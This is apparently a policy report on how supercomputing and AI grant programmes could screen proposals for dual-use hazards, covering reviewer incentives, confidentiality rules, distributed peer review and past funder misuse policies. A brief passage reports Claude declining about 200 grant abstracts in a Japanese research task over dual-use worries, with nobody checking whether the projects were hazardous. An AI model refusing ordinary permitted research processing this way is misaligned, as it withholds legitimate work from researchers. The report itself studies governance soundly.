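The language model missed more than half. Nagarajappa and colleagues had made it strict, with extra rules that excluded certain phrases, and they were not trying to compare models, so a newer model with better instructions might do much better. The keywords' success is also unlikely to carry over to recognising hazardous projects. Applicants use a call's vocabulary to show that they fit it, but they have no such reason to use the vocabulary of hazard. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which researchers had given a microbe a pathogenic function by adding a gene from another species, and only 12 of them used the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract.

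Even an imperfect screen could be practical in a small competition. If 1% of INCITE's 142 proposals were hazardous, and a screen found them as well as the Indian keywords found relevant proposals, the screen would flag about 26 proposals, one of them hazardous. A specialist could read 26 proposals in a week or two. But if the panel treated unflagged proposals as safe, it could overlook a hazardous project that the screen had missed.

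Language models do worse with raw biological data. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which five models judged 200 sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. All five did much worse than a specialised classifier, which caught 63% of the toxin stand-ins while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus gave a verdict on only 29 of the 100 toxin stand-ins but on 82 of the 100 harmless sequences, so treating every missing verdict as a flag would have caught 71% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless sequences. Supercomputer programmes could make little use of either tool at the proposal stage, since INCITE does not require applicants to list their sequences.

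Something similar happened by accident in Japan, when researchers trying to detect AI-written grant abstracts asked Claude to process 49,683 summaries of funded projects. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that Claude declined about 200 of them, or 0.4%, over viruses and other material with possible dual-use or weapons concerns. The refusals reflect how cautious the developer had made the model, and nobody checked whether the projects were dangerous. Still, a list of about 200 projects is short enough for people to read.

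Research on using AI for ordinary grant review has mostly left out misuse, as have the forms human reviewers use. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested whether models noticed changes to the funding, timeline, competency, alignment, clarity and impact of six British proposals.

In the UK, AIRR's reviewers could not use such a tool even if it worked well. To protect applicants' confidentiality, the government's guidance forbids them to prepare reviews with generative AI or to give review documents to any AI model. UKRI could perhaps screen proposals with such a tool on its own computers if it changed the rule and told applicants. For now, a weather modeller reviewing a proposal would probably break the rules by asking a chatbot what a protein in it does, and the guidance provides no specialist to ask instead.

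## Whether reviewers have reason to report a hazard

A reviewer who recognises a hazard still has to decide whether to mention it. None of the main programmes asks directly about misuse, so reviewers can do everything required of them without raising the subject. Raising it takes extra work and may hurt a colleague, and the reviewer gets nothing in return.

### What a warning costs the reviewer

ACCESS reviewers are volunteers who serve terms of about three years. They can usually comment on a team's method from what they already know. To write a useful warning about misuse, they would have to explain who could misuse the results, how, and why the published literature doesn't already make it possible. That could easily take a day of reading outside their field.

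Reviewers would also have to work out whom to tell. Programmes already tell them whom to contact about conflicts of interest. ACCESS encourages committee members to ask its allocation coordinator about a possible conflict at any time, and the coordinator decides what to do and records the decision. NSF tells members of its grant panels to stop work immediately and contact their programme officer if they think they have a conflict. A reviewer worried about misuse could write to the same people, but neither set of rules has a procedure for hazards.

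A mistaken warning can hurt an honest team. INCITE holds one competition a year, so a team that loses an award over an unfounded suspicion has to wait a year to try again. Reviewers also have to word a warning carefully. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council, part of UKRI, tells reviewers in its *Peer review service standards and code of practice* never to confuse judging an application with judging the applicants, and it does not accept comments that others might construe as personally defamatory. A careful warning would meet these rules because it concerns what a third party could do with the results, but the applicants may still take it as an accusation.

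Reviewers also share an interest with the people they review. They usually work in the same field, so any new restrictions their warnings lead to will apply to their own projects. NIH's suspensions of tuberculosis research in 2025 showed microbiologists how widely officials can apply a category once they start looking for research that fits it. A reviewer who remembers that may prefer to suggest a safer method in the comments rather than report a hazard. This need not be selfish, since the reviewer may sincerely believe that outsiders would overreact.

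### Scoring a hazardous project by its impact

The way reviewers score proposals can also favour a hazardous project. A result is valuable partly because it is new and because people can do a lot with it, and the same qualities can make it dangerous.

Suppose that a university team applies to INCITE to train an AI model that finds flaws in the software of electricity substations. The team could test the model on controllers that grid companies use today, or on retired ones whose flaws are already public. A reviewer using INCITE's questionnaire might assess the two versions like this:

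| Question | Controllers in use | Retired controllers |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the problem, and how likely is a major advance? | Very important; the model may find flaws that nobody knows about | Less important; the flaws are already known |
| How original is the work? | The first attempt on this scale | Close to earlier studies |
| What is its broader impact? | Grid companies could repair their equipment | Researchers would get a useful benchmark |
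| Are the method, team and computing request sound? | Yes | Yes |
| Summary rating | Excellent | Good |
| *Added question:* Could someone readily misuse the results to cause serious harm, and has the team limited that risk? | Yes, and the team plans to release the model without first warning the manufacturers | Much less directly, though someone could later run the model on newer equipment |

A reviewer using INCITE's questions has good reason to prefer the first version. The more unknown flaws the model finds, the greater the project's impact and the more useful the model is to an attacker. A cautious team that chose the second version would get a lower rating.

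The reviewer should still rate the first version "Excellent", because the added question does not make it worse science. But the reviewer now has to look for a plan to warn the manufacturers, and would notice that there isn't one. The team could fix this with little effort through coordinated disclosure. Without the question, a reviewer who thought of this might not mention it, because it has no bearing on the rating.

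INCITE describes its mission as "high-risk, high-payoff science", where the risk is that the project will fail. A reviewer who tries to warn of a hazard by writing only that a project is "high-risk" may therefore appear to be praising its ambition.

This link between impact and hazard has been argued but not measured. Many high-impact projects are harmless, including most work on atomic nuclei or distant galaxies. The best evidence concerns only half of the argument. In a trial by the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, both applicants and expert panellists gave originality more weight than any other criterion, according to *Applicants as reviewers*. Nobody in the trial assessed whether the more original proposals were also more hazardous.

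### Whom a reviewer may consult

A reviewer who is unsure about a hazard would naturally ask a specialist, but confidentiality rules generally forbid it. The rules make sense because a proposal contains a team's unpublished ideas, and applicants would write less candidly if reviewers could share them.

NSF's form for panellists, revised in January 2026, prohibits them from sharing anything in a proposal with a colleague who is not authorised to see it. NSF treats violations as research misconduct and refers them to its inspector general. An earlier version of the form allowed panellists to ask the programme officer for permission to consult a colleague they believed could contribute substantially to the review. The 2026 form no longer mentions this, although NSF can presumably still authorise someone.

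At NIH, reviewers certify under penalty of perjury that they will keep applications confidential. If they break the rules, NIH can end their service and seek to have them barred from awards across the federal government. However, NIH itself may send an application to qualified outside experts for an opinion. ACCESS can likewise bring in external reviewers for its largest requests if nobody on the committee has the expertise. The rules therefore allow a specialist to see a proposal, but the reviewer has to persuade an official to ask one.

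Funders do enforce confidentiality. NSF barred one reviewer from reviewing for two years after he argued with a PI at a conference and then emailed journal editors about what he considered a flaw in the PI's proposal (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Closeout Memorandum*, 2021). Another reviewer faced an investigation after he gave a colleague a copy of a funded proposal that he wrongly believed was now public (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Closeout Memorandum*, 2017). Neither case involved misuse of research, but a reviewer who has heard of them will hesitate to email a virologist about a proposal.

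The 2026 form makes one relevant exception in a footnote, which preserves panellists' existing rights to report "a substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. This would protect someone who found a plan to release a pathogen. It is much less suited to the usual case, in which a reviewer is only worried that others might misuse honest research. Whistleblowing is also a drastic step for someone who just wants a second opinion.

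Conflict-of-interest rules favor reporting, because they exclude some of the people most likely to protect a colleague. ACCESS's committee members may not review requests from their own institution, from anyone they have published with in the past four years, or from anyone who was their thesis student or adviser in the past ten. A member who leads one of the largest requests must miss the whole meeting at which it is reviewed, so nobody there can gain by blocking a competitor's request. But the rules also exclude people who know the work well, and in a small field they might exclude every specialist an official would want to consult.

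### Distributed peer review at AIRR

The UK's AIRR has competing applicants review one another's proposals, which ACCESS forbids. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed such a system for telescopes in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), and several observatories have since adopted or tested it. UK funders like it because it is fast. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that a UKRI trial cut about three months from the process, making it 53–65% faster than a typical UKRI call. The government plans to introduce the method at all of UKRI's research councils, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

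Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for 2026, each applicant reviews up to five proposals within three to four weeks. UKRI automatically rejects the application of anyone who doesn't deliver their reviews on time. It also rejects applicants who misuse the system, for example by giving consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores. These rules ensure that someone reads each proposal, but a reviewer who stops to investigate a possible hazard risks missing the deadline.

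AIRR's form discourages a private warning. Reviewers give a star rating and write comments, which UKRI passes to the applicants unedited. The form also has a box for notes that applicants cannot see, but UKRI tells reviewers not to use the box because UKRI will ignore anything written there. A reviewer could email UKRI, or decline the review and explain why, since UKRI receives the explanation. But a reviewer who declines no longer rates the proposal, and the other reviewers may not notice the hazard.

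A reviewer who warns of a hazard in the comments can at least do so under the ethics criterion, where the subject belongs. The guidance advises writing at least 250 words in total, or about 60 for each of the four criteria. Longer comments are welcome, but an applicant with five reviews to finish may stop there.

### Whether applicants would report their rivals or protect their peers

If applicants competed directly with the people they reviewed, they could exaggerate a hazard to eliminate a rival. An accusation of danger would be especially useful because it is hard to disprove. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues point out in *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review* that strategic reviewing is a known problem wherever authors judge one another's work.

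AIRR largely removes this incentive. Applicants score proposals in a different pool from their own, so their scores don't affect their own ranking. According to the *AI open access call*, each pool also has its own share of the GPU-hours, so if a false warning stops a project in one pool, none of its time goes to a reviewer in the other. An applicant might still want to delay a rival who is about to publish the same result, but this is a weaker motive than winning computer time.

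But the pools don't give anyone a reason to report a real hazard. Suppose a team has asked for 500,000 GPU-hours and has a 30% chance of getting them. If a harsh review adds even a 1% risk that UKRI will reject the team's own application, the team's expected loss is 500,000 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 1,500 GPU-hours. One well-explained low score should carry less than a 1% risk, since UKRI's rule is aimed at misuse of the system. But the team gains no GPU-hours by reporting a hazard, so even a small risk gives it a reason to stay silent.

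Two pools can also encourage leniency by allowing two applicants to review each other. If they work in a small field and guess who is reading their proposals, each has a reason to be kind. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), written for a different call, describes an algorithm that avoids such pairs. It also describes moderators who check the reviews and can recommend excluding some. These moderators could also pass a warning to UKRI's staff, although their stated job is to check that reviewers followed the guidelines. The AIRR guidance for 2026 mentions neither the algorithm nor the moderators.

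Even if an applicant reviewing a hazardous project gives it a low score, the project may still go ahead. Suppose four reviewers give it five stars and the fifth gives it three because of the hazard. The average falls from 5 to 4.6. UKRI might then move the project from the top tier to the middle one, where it uses a partial lottery. If middle-tier projects had a 40% chance of an award, so would the hazardous project. Partial randomisation gives applicants less reason to mark down rivals, but it also weakens an honest warning. UKRI and ministry staff could still refuse the project if they noticed the reviewer's comment about the hazard and took it seriously.

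Some methods of combining scores would remove the warning. The Volkswagen Foundation's trial ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme scores. This protects applicants from a spiteful reviewer, but if only one of five reviewers recognises a hazard, that reviewer's score is the one it is most likely to leave out. The AIRR guidance does not explain how UKRI combines the star ratings.

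### What the trials found

The Volkswagen trial put 140 proposals through both distributed review and a conventional panel. In the distributed review, 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals. The applicants recommended ten for funding and the panel eleven, with three in common. Differences between reviewers explained 20% of the variation in scores, compared with 9% for differences between proposals. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025), which draws on the same research, reports that gaming did not appear to be widespread. Since the applicants were competing directly, this is good evidence against frequent over-reporting, although scores were combined using a trimmed mean, which reduced the benefit of giving an unfair score.

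Astronomers have much more data. In 2021, ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, switched most of its proposals from panels to distributed review, in which each applicant team names a reviewer to rank ten proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared more than 20,000 proposals under the two systems and found similar overall patterns in the rankings. Reviewers rated 54% of one another's comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing may contribute to the low-quality comments.

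The loss of discussion matters more for hazards than these averages suggest. ALMA's distributed reviewers can change their rankings after reading one another's anonymous comments, but they changed only 6.5% of them. As a result, about 6% of the proposals in the top 15% dropped out of that group. In a simulation based on the old panels' scores, discussion moved 31% out of the top group. These changes reflect ordinary scientific arguments, but they suggest that one worried reviewer would have a better chance of persuading colleagues in a meeting, as at INCITE, than in writing. AIRR's guidance does not provide for reviewers to see one another's comments.

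Smaller trials offer less evidence. The European Southern Observatory's trial involved 172 proposals and used volunteers, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), so it can't show how people behave when they review only to keep their own application from being rejected. At the Gemini Observatory, applicants' rankings partly matched those of the usual committee, but the trial didn't include the committee's favourite proposals, according to *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014).

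None of these trials measured whether reviewers reported potential misuse. ALMA's proposals are mostly about stars and galaxies, and Carpenter and Corvillón warn that even their data might not reveal differences for rare types of proposal. The results therefore give some reason to expect little false reporting at AIRR, but the argument that reviewers will under-report depends mainly on the incentives.

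### Duty, reputation and fear of scandal

Scientists do many things that their incentives alone would not explain. Careless comments would have been enough to save ALMA reviewers' own proposals, yet their peers judged nine-tenths of the reviews adequate or better. The NSF reviewer who emailed journal editors did so over a perceived flaw in a colleague's work, though personal animosity may have played a part. A reviewer who seriously believed that a project could help start a pandemic would probably tell someone, even if the review form didn't cover it.

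This sense of duty is strongest when the danger is obvious. In a doubtful case, a conscientious reviewer may feel an equal duty to be fair to the applicants, keep the proposal confidential and stick to the published criteria. ESRC tells its reviewers to assess applications solely on their merits under those criteria. If the criteria do not include misuse, a reviewer can stay silent and believe that doing so is professional.

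Reputation gives reviewers less reason to speak up, because most of them are anonymous. NSF forbids panellists to reveal that they served on a particular panel. If a publicly funded project caused a scandal, journalists would ask about the PI, the computing centre and the officials who approved it, but they would probably never learn who reviewed the proposal. A reviewer who prevented a scandal would get no public credit either. Panel meetings change this a little, because the other members hear who raised a concern and can judge whether it was sensible.

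Programme managers and centre directors have more to fear from a scandal than reviewers do, which could make them take a warning seriously. But it could also make them reluctant to receive one in writing, because a record that they knew about the hazard would make a later scandal worse.

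## What happened when funders added misuse questions

A reviewer who would never volunteer a warning may still answer a direct question about misuse, and several organisations have tried asking one. Three large British funders of biomedical research have done so since 2005. The European Union appraises the ethics of proposals it intends to fund, and Stanford University withholds some AI grants until a panel has considered what harm the project could do. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has asked authors similar questions, and US agencies have searched their own portfolios for hazardous projects.

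None of these trials involved computer time. They give decent evidence that researchers think more about harm when a funder requires it, but almost no evidence that a question about misuse has stopped a dangerous project. Poor records partly explain this lack of evidence. For *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) looked for organisations that manage the biological risks of research. They started with 380, found signs of a working practice at 52, and published case studies of eight. Even organisations with established practices had rarely documented them formally and were reluctant to share them publicly.

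### Three British funders

The Medical Research Council (MRC), the Wellcome Trust (a charity now called Wellcome) and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) published a joint policy on research misuse in September 2005. Together they were spending about £1.2 billion a year. Carr (2006), in *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities*, explains that the Fink report influenced the three funders and that they consulted 32 members of their own committees.

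The funders agreed on four changes, according to the text the Wellcome Trust gave a parliamentary committee in 2008. They added a question about misuse to the application form and told referees to consider it. They wrote a procedure for committees to follow when someone raised a concern, and they added misuse to their guidelines on good research practice. On paper, these changes supplied most of what INCITE's review lacks: a prompt for the applicant, a prompt for the reviewer, and instructions for the official who receives a warning.

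The new questions produced very few flags. Rappert reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that by the end of 2006, Wellcome had picked out three proposals for extra scrutiny and decided that, on balance, none was a concern. Between 2009 and early 2014, Wellcome flagged two. Both failed on scientific merit, so Wellcome did not have to decide whether to reject good science because it was dangerous.

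These figures cover only one of the three funders and don't include the total number of applications. If Wellcome received 1,000 applications a year, two flags in about five years would be a rate of one in 2,500. At that rate, INCITE, which had 142 proposals in its 2026 round, would flag one roughly every 18 years.

Such a low number could mean that hazardous proposals are rare, or that reviewers missed them or set a very high bar. Rappert thinks the usual way of assessing projects is a large part of the reason. Reviewers assess each project separately, and because science builds on earlier work, someone can nearly always argue that the dangerous part was already known. Reviewers also tend to assume a project's benefits while demanding evidence of its risks.

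A more reassuring possibility is that researchers drop or alter their riskiest ideas before they apply, so funders see few of them. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research, for example whom they worked with or what they communicated. Only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to do so.

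The funders acknowledged in 2005 that the changes would not be enough to stop someone who intended misuse from the start. Ten years later, BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Position statement on dual use research of concern and research misuse* added that it can be extremely hard to tell from an application which projects will produce dangerous results. The funders promised not to fund a proposal with a serious risk that nobody could resolve, and expected such cases to be extremely rare. They left most monitoring after the award to universities and institutes.

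BBSRC and MRC, now part of UKRI, have revised the policy. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced a new question on the application form from early 2026. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* sets out the current rules, which date from June 2026 and explicitly cover computation. Its examples include designing the genes that make a microbe cause disease, AI-driven experiments without human intervention, and unrestricted access to predictive tools.

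Under these rules, reviewers "must raise any concerns". UKRI can then consult a security expert, require a formal risk assessment before the work starts, or attach conditions to the award. It promises applicants that declaring a risk will not count against them in the funding decision. It also distinguishes misuse from "high risk" in the sense of uncertain results, two meanings that a reviewer could confuse when reading INCITE's phrase "high-risk, high-payoff". Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* also requires researchers to tell the funder if a project's risk changes significantly or if they unexpectedly create an organism with high-risk traits.

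### The European Union's ethics appraisal

The EU asks many more applicants, but about a much wider range of subjects. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, applicants filled in an ethics checklist that covered human participants, personal data, animals and work outside the EU. The checklist had separate entries for military "dual use" and for misuse. Scientific experts scored the proposals first, and only proposals in line for funding went on to ethics screening, usually by two or more independent ethics experts. Some serious or complex cases then got a fuller assessment.

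Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*, studied 8,482 proposals from three schemes for postdoctoral fellowships, doctoral training networks and frontier research. The ethics appraisal attached conditions to 4,936 of them (58%). The rest either raised no ethics issues or dealt with them adequately. The EU could also reject a proposal on ethical grounds but very rarely did.

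Few of the conditions concerned misuse, which applicants and experts seldom identified, so the 58% rate is weak evidence of strict screening for it. Most conditions were about human participants, personal data, safety or countries outside the EU. Horizon 2020 also sent some proposals to a separate security review, which Buljan and colleagues did not study.

Many of the requirements were also due late. For the fellowships and training networks, more than 99% were due after the grant agreement, typically in the third month of a fellowship and the twelfth month of a network. For frontier research, the share was 26%. A deadline in month twelve is early enough to improve a plan for storing personal data, but by then a team could have obtained and published a hazardous result.

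The study's most useful finding for computing is that applicants declared far fewer issues than the experts found, about 8,000 compared with about 18,300 in the 4,936 proposals. In the physical sciences and engineering, the fields closest to most supercomputing, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants had declared.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to applicants because Buljan and colleagues left out the proposals that passed without conditions, including any in which applicants had handled every issue correctly. They also treated the experts' judgement as correct and could not read the proposals to check it. Even so, these applicants had a checklist and still overlooked a great deal, and they did not improve between 2016 and 2019. A computing call that relied on PIs to declare hazards would probably miss many of them, even if every PI answered honestly.

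### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's review is the closest of the five to a misuse check on computing projects, because it covers AI research and takes place before funding is released. Since 2020, researchers applying for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to describe their project's risks to society and what they will do about them.

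HAI first judges the proposals on merit and picks the ones it wants to fund. A faculty panel, ranging from computer scientists and doctors to philosophers and sociologists, then reads the statements. At least two panellists read each one. The panellists rate their concern from 1 to 5, meet to discuss the difficult cases, and send comments to the researchers. HAI releases the grant only when this process is complete. The panel can recommend that HAI refuse a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

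According to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from the teams behind all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller seed grants (29%). Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. In the end the panel supported all 41 proposals.

In a survey covering 23 of the 35 seed projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied for the grants because of the review. The survey recorded what researchers believed about their projects, but nobody measured whether the projects became safer.

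The changes were often modest. One team planned to build AI models that would interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The researchers recognised that authoritarian governments could use such models for surveillance, but argued that those governments could already collect the data they would need, and promised to stick to sustainability. The panellists objected that naming a danger does not prevent it, but they did not require a reply. Another team, developing sensors to detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, though an employer who wanted to spy on staff could still leave the protections out.

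Stanford learned how to ask the question from early statements, in which researchers tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. On its form, Stanford now asks them for general principles that would reduce the risk and for the specific design decisions that put those principles into practice.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, according to comments Stanford HAI (2024) sent to NSF. "Motivated misuse" came up in 61% of HAI's projects, more often than anything except bias. Wellcome flagged two applications in about five years. Differences in how dangerous the research was can't fully explain so wide a gap. Stanford's panel counts any misuse worth discussing, such as an insurer using a cancer-diagnosis tool to deny claims, while Wellcome counts only proposals that someone thought serious enough to put before a committee. A computing programme could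 get a flag rate near either figure, depending on how it worded the question.

One of Stanford's cases closely resembles the work of Urbina and colleagues. A team proposed an algorithm to predict which new chemicals are toxic. After reading the examples on the form, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users.

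The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The Stanford team faced the problem while it was still designing its tool, whereas Urbina and colleagues considered misuse only after they had built their model. Stanford HAI does not report what the team finally built.

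### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including any possible harm. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist, on which authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" when asked whether they had discussed negative effects. The organisers also sent some papers to ethics reviewers. In 2020 they rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

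Bernstein and colleagues point out that a conference can enforce such a requirement only at the end of the research, long after the team has settled on its data and methods. A team rejected at that stage loses a publication, but it still has the results and can post them online the same day. Computing programmes have the advantage of seeing a proposal before the main calculation starts. They could still repeat the other part of NeurIPS's experience, in which a question that called for a written answer became a box to tick within a year.

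### US agencies' reviews of their own projects

The 2012 US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) required agencies to review the projects they already funded as well as new proposals. If a project was DURC, the researchers had to write a plan to reduce the risk, as *One Study, Two Paths* explains. If they could not produce an acceptable plan, the agency could ask them to withhold details from publication, classify the work or end the funding.

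Figures from these reviews are scarce. According to Rappert, the director of NIH's infectious-disease institute said that in recent decades NIH had never had to conclude in hindsight that it had funded or published research improperly. That would be true whether NIH checked every project carefully or rarely reviewed its past decisions.

The outcome of a review can depend on a wrong prediction. In 2014 the EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, proposed to modify coronaviruses to find out how likely they were to cause a pandemic. NIH did not expect the modified viruses to spread more easily or cause worse disease in people, so it decided that its special review for potential pandemic pathogens did not apply.

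Some of the viruses later proved more virulent than the original strain in animals engineered to respond more like humans. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* criticises NIH's decision as inconsistent with the project's stated goal. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, rejected a similar proposal from the same organisation. Funders reject proposals for many reasons, so the rejection alone does not show that a review for hazards worked.

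The White House ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy before that policy could produce any results. The only recent figure comes from NIH's 2025 search for dangerous gain-of-function research, which led to more than 40 suspended awards. Officials did not halt work on this scale in any of the other trials. It is unclear how much of the halted work was dangerous, since NIH's own specialists had proposed a shorter list. The 2025 order's definition also covers accidents, so the figure is not a count of projects that someone could turn into a weapon.

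### Who asks, who judges and when

| Trial | Who judges | When | Strongest power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British funders, from 2005 | Scientific referees and funding committees, after applicants declare risks | Before the award | Refuse, or fund with conditions | Wellcome flagged three proposals by the end of 2006 and two from 2009 to early 2014, and refused none over misuse |
| EU, Horizon 2020 | Ethics experts, after applicants fill in a checklist | After scientific scoring, with many conditions due during the project | Refuse | Conditions on 58% of proposals, few of them about misuse; refusals very rare |
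| Stanford, from 2020 | A faculty panel, after applicants write a statement | After merit review, before HAI releases the money | Delay the grant and recommend refusal | 16 of the first 41 teams had to respond; the panel supported all 41 |
| NeurIPS, from 2020 | Conference reviewers and ethics reviewers | After the research | Reject the paper | Four rejections in 2020 |
| US agencies, from 2012 | Agency officials | Before the award and during the project | Classify the work or end its funding | More than 40 awards suspended in 2025, under a new definition |

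The EU and Stanford gave the question to separate reviewers, who raised concerns about far more proposals than Wellcome's scientific referees and committees did. Part of the difference comes from the breadth of the questions, and part may come from how much attention the reviewers gave them. An ethics panel has no other job, whereas a scientific referee who has just spent two hours on the method may give misuse a minute at the end.

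All five had some way to block a project or a paper, but they rarely blocked one because of misuse concerns. They mostly asked for a better plan.

### Thinking about harm and preventing it

To show that a misuse question had stopped dangerous work, a funder would need to point to a proposal it wanted to fund on merit, a specific way to misuse the results, and a refusal or redesign that removed the danger. Stanford's toxicity project had only the first two. Wellcome's two later cases involved at most a possible misuse, and the science wasn't good enough to fund anyway.

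The lack of refusals does not show that the questions failed either. If one proposal in 1,000 were dangerous enough to refuse, there would be a 96% chance that Stanford's first 41 proposals included none, and an 85% chance that even 160 proposals would include none. The 8,482 Horizon 2020 proposals would include eight or nine, enough to test the questions, but Buljan and colleagues' data do not show whether the EU refused any proposals over misuse. A question on the form may also deter a few people from applying, and funders cannot count them.

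There is better evidence that the questions made researchers reflect, though it comes mostly from their own accounts. Reflection matters because some remedies take little effort, such as warning manufacturers before releasing a tool that finds flaws in their software. A direct question would probably prompt most honest teams to think of that, but it wouldn't sway a team that had already thought of it and chosen not to do it.

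### What carries over to computer time

Stanford's results should carry over best to big annual competitions such as INCITE. INCITE has more than six months between its deadline and the start of its awards, which leaves time for a panel to question a few teams. Its awards are large, so teams have good reason to answer. INCITE could also withhold accounts, which teams need to run jobs.

Misuse review is much harder to add to the quick routes. EuroHPC decides on Playground requests within two working days, and no faculty panel could meet that deadline. Setting conditions to be met after the award would not help much either. A team with an AIRR Gateway award must use its time within three months, so if it had until the third month to meet a condition, as many Horizon 2020 fellows did, it might meet it just as the computing ended. Teams on these routes also have the least to lose, because they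 can often find the same amount of computing elsewhere.

Funders' questions can protect a computing programme only if its users have grants from those funders. A biologist with an MRC grant will have answered a question about misuse before asking for computer time, and a team in a Horizon project will have been through the ethics appraisal. But many allocations go to projects without a grant. Even when a project has one, the funder will have considered the project as a whole, perhaps years earlier, and may never have seen the particular calculation. This gap matters most at ACCESS, which relies on the funder's review whenever there is one.

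The trials also provide little evidence about cybersecurity or the training of general-purpose AI models. The British and American schemes centered on biology, and the EU's misuse category is broader but seldom came up. Only Stanford and NeurIPS dealt mainly with AI, and neither has published what happened to its most dangerous cases.

Specialists may also be hard to find. Greene, Brink and colleagues report that some organisations struggled to get the expertise they thought they needed, although all of them worked in the life sciences. However, one of their eight case studies covers the Joint Genome Institute, a DOE facility that sequences and synthesises DNA for outside researchers. The department that runs INCITE therefore already has a facility that manages the biological risks of outside users' projects.

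In the UK, the rules may already apply to computer time. UKRI applies its 2026 statement to all the research it funds that touches on biology or biomedicine, whatever the funding mechanism, and it awards AIRR time jointly with the government. The British wording leaves less room than the US policy for the objection that GPU-hours are not funding. If the statement does apply, anyone who reviews a protein-design project for Isambard-AI must raise concerns about misuse, although the word "misuse" does not appear in AIRR's 2026 call.

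## Proposals for a dual-use check in computing calls

A duty to raise concerns has little effect unless the review form has a place to record them. Since 2021, researchers, officials and legislators have proposed several checks on publicly funded computing, but few concern merit review. Most deal with privacy, research ethics in general or applicants' ties to foreign governments. Of the main proposals, only one, for EuroHPC, would specifically have the people who score projects look for dangerous uses.

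### Plans for NAIRR

The American proposals began with a Stanford plan for a "national research cloud", another name for the planned NAIRR. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving eligible researchers a base level of computing without reviewing their individual projects. Researchers who needed more computing, or who wanted restricted data, would submit an ethics impact statement on the project's possible effects on society and how they would reduce any harm. An outside panel would assess the statement with the rest of the application.

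Ho and colleagues considered an ethics review of every project but rejected it because it would take a lot of staff time, many projects would be too undeveloped to assess, and teams often make important design choices after the work has started. They also worried about academic freedom, because a government body that judged research by vague standards might judge it differently under each administration. For projects on base-level computing, they proposed a process in which anyone who wanted the programme to revoke a researcher's access would file a written complaint with evidence.

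Complaints are better suited to stopping misconduct than to preventing misuse. A complaint could stop a team that was mishandling medical records, but if the danger is that others could misuse a published method, the complaint will probably come after publication.

Congress had created a task force in January 2021 to plan NAIRR in detail. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) also proposed closer review for larger requests. Staff would decide within two weeks on requests for about $1,000 of computing, and panels would review larger ones every quarter. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1,000 buys 400 GPU-hours, more than twice what a team would need to adapt a 40-billion-parameter DNA model by training it on another billion letters of DNA.

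The task force wanted an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people to help write criteria for judging proposals, covering privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A project that used public gene sequences to predict which viruses will spread more easily might satisfy all three. The board would also advise on "AI risks and blind spots", which could include misuse, but the task force did not connect that advice to decisions on proposals.

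The task force also adopted the Five Safes, a framework for protecting sensitive data: safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. "Safe outputs" means preventing the unauthorised disclosure of protected data, not checking for hazardous results.

The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a House bill to establish NAIRR in law, would go further by requiring both a review process for applications and audits of the research on "privacy, ethics, safety, security, and trustworthiness". The audits are unusual, since most programmes never check whether a team is running the work that reviewers approved. The bill would also let staff, researchers, students and members of the public report violations of NAIRR's guidance on scientific integrity, anonymously if they wished. That guidance would have to cover the effects of research, so reviewers might be able to use the same process to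 report a project that worried them.

The clause on review is ambiguous because its closing words, "of artificial intelligence systems developed using resources of the NAIRR", may or may not limit the whole list. If they do, NAIRR would have to review a project that trains a model to design toxins, but not one that uses an existing model to design them.

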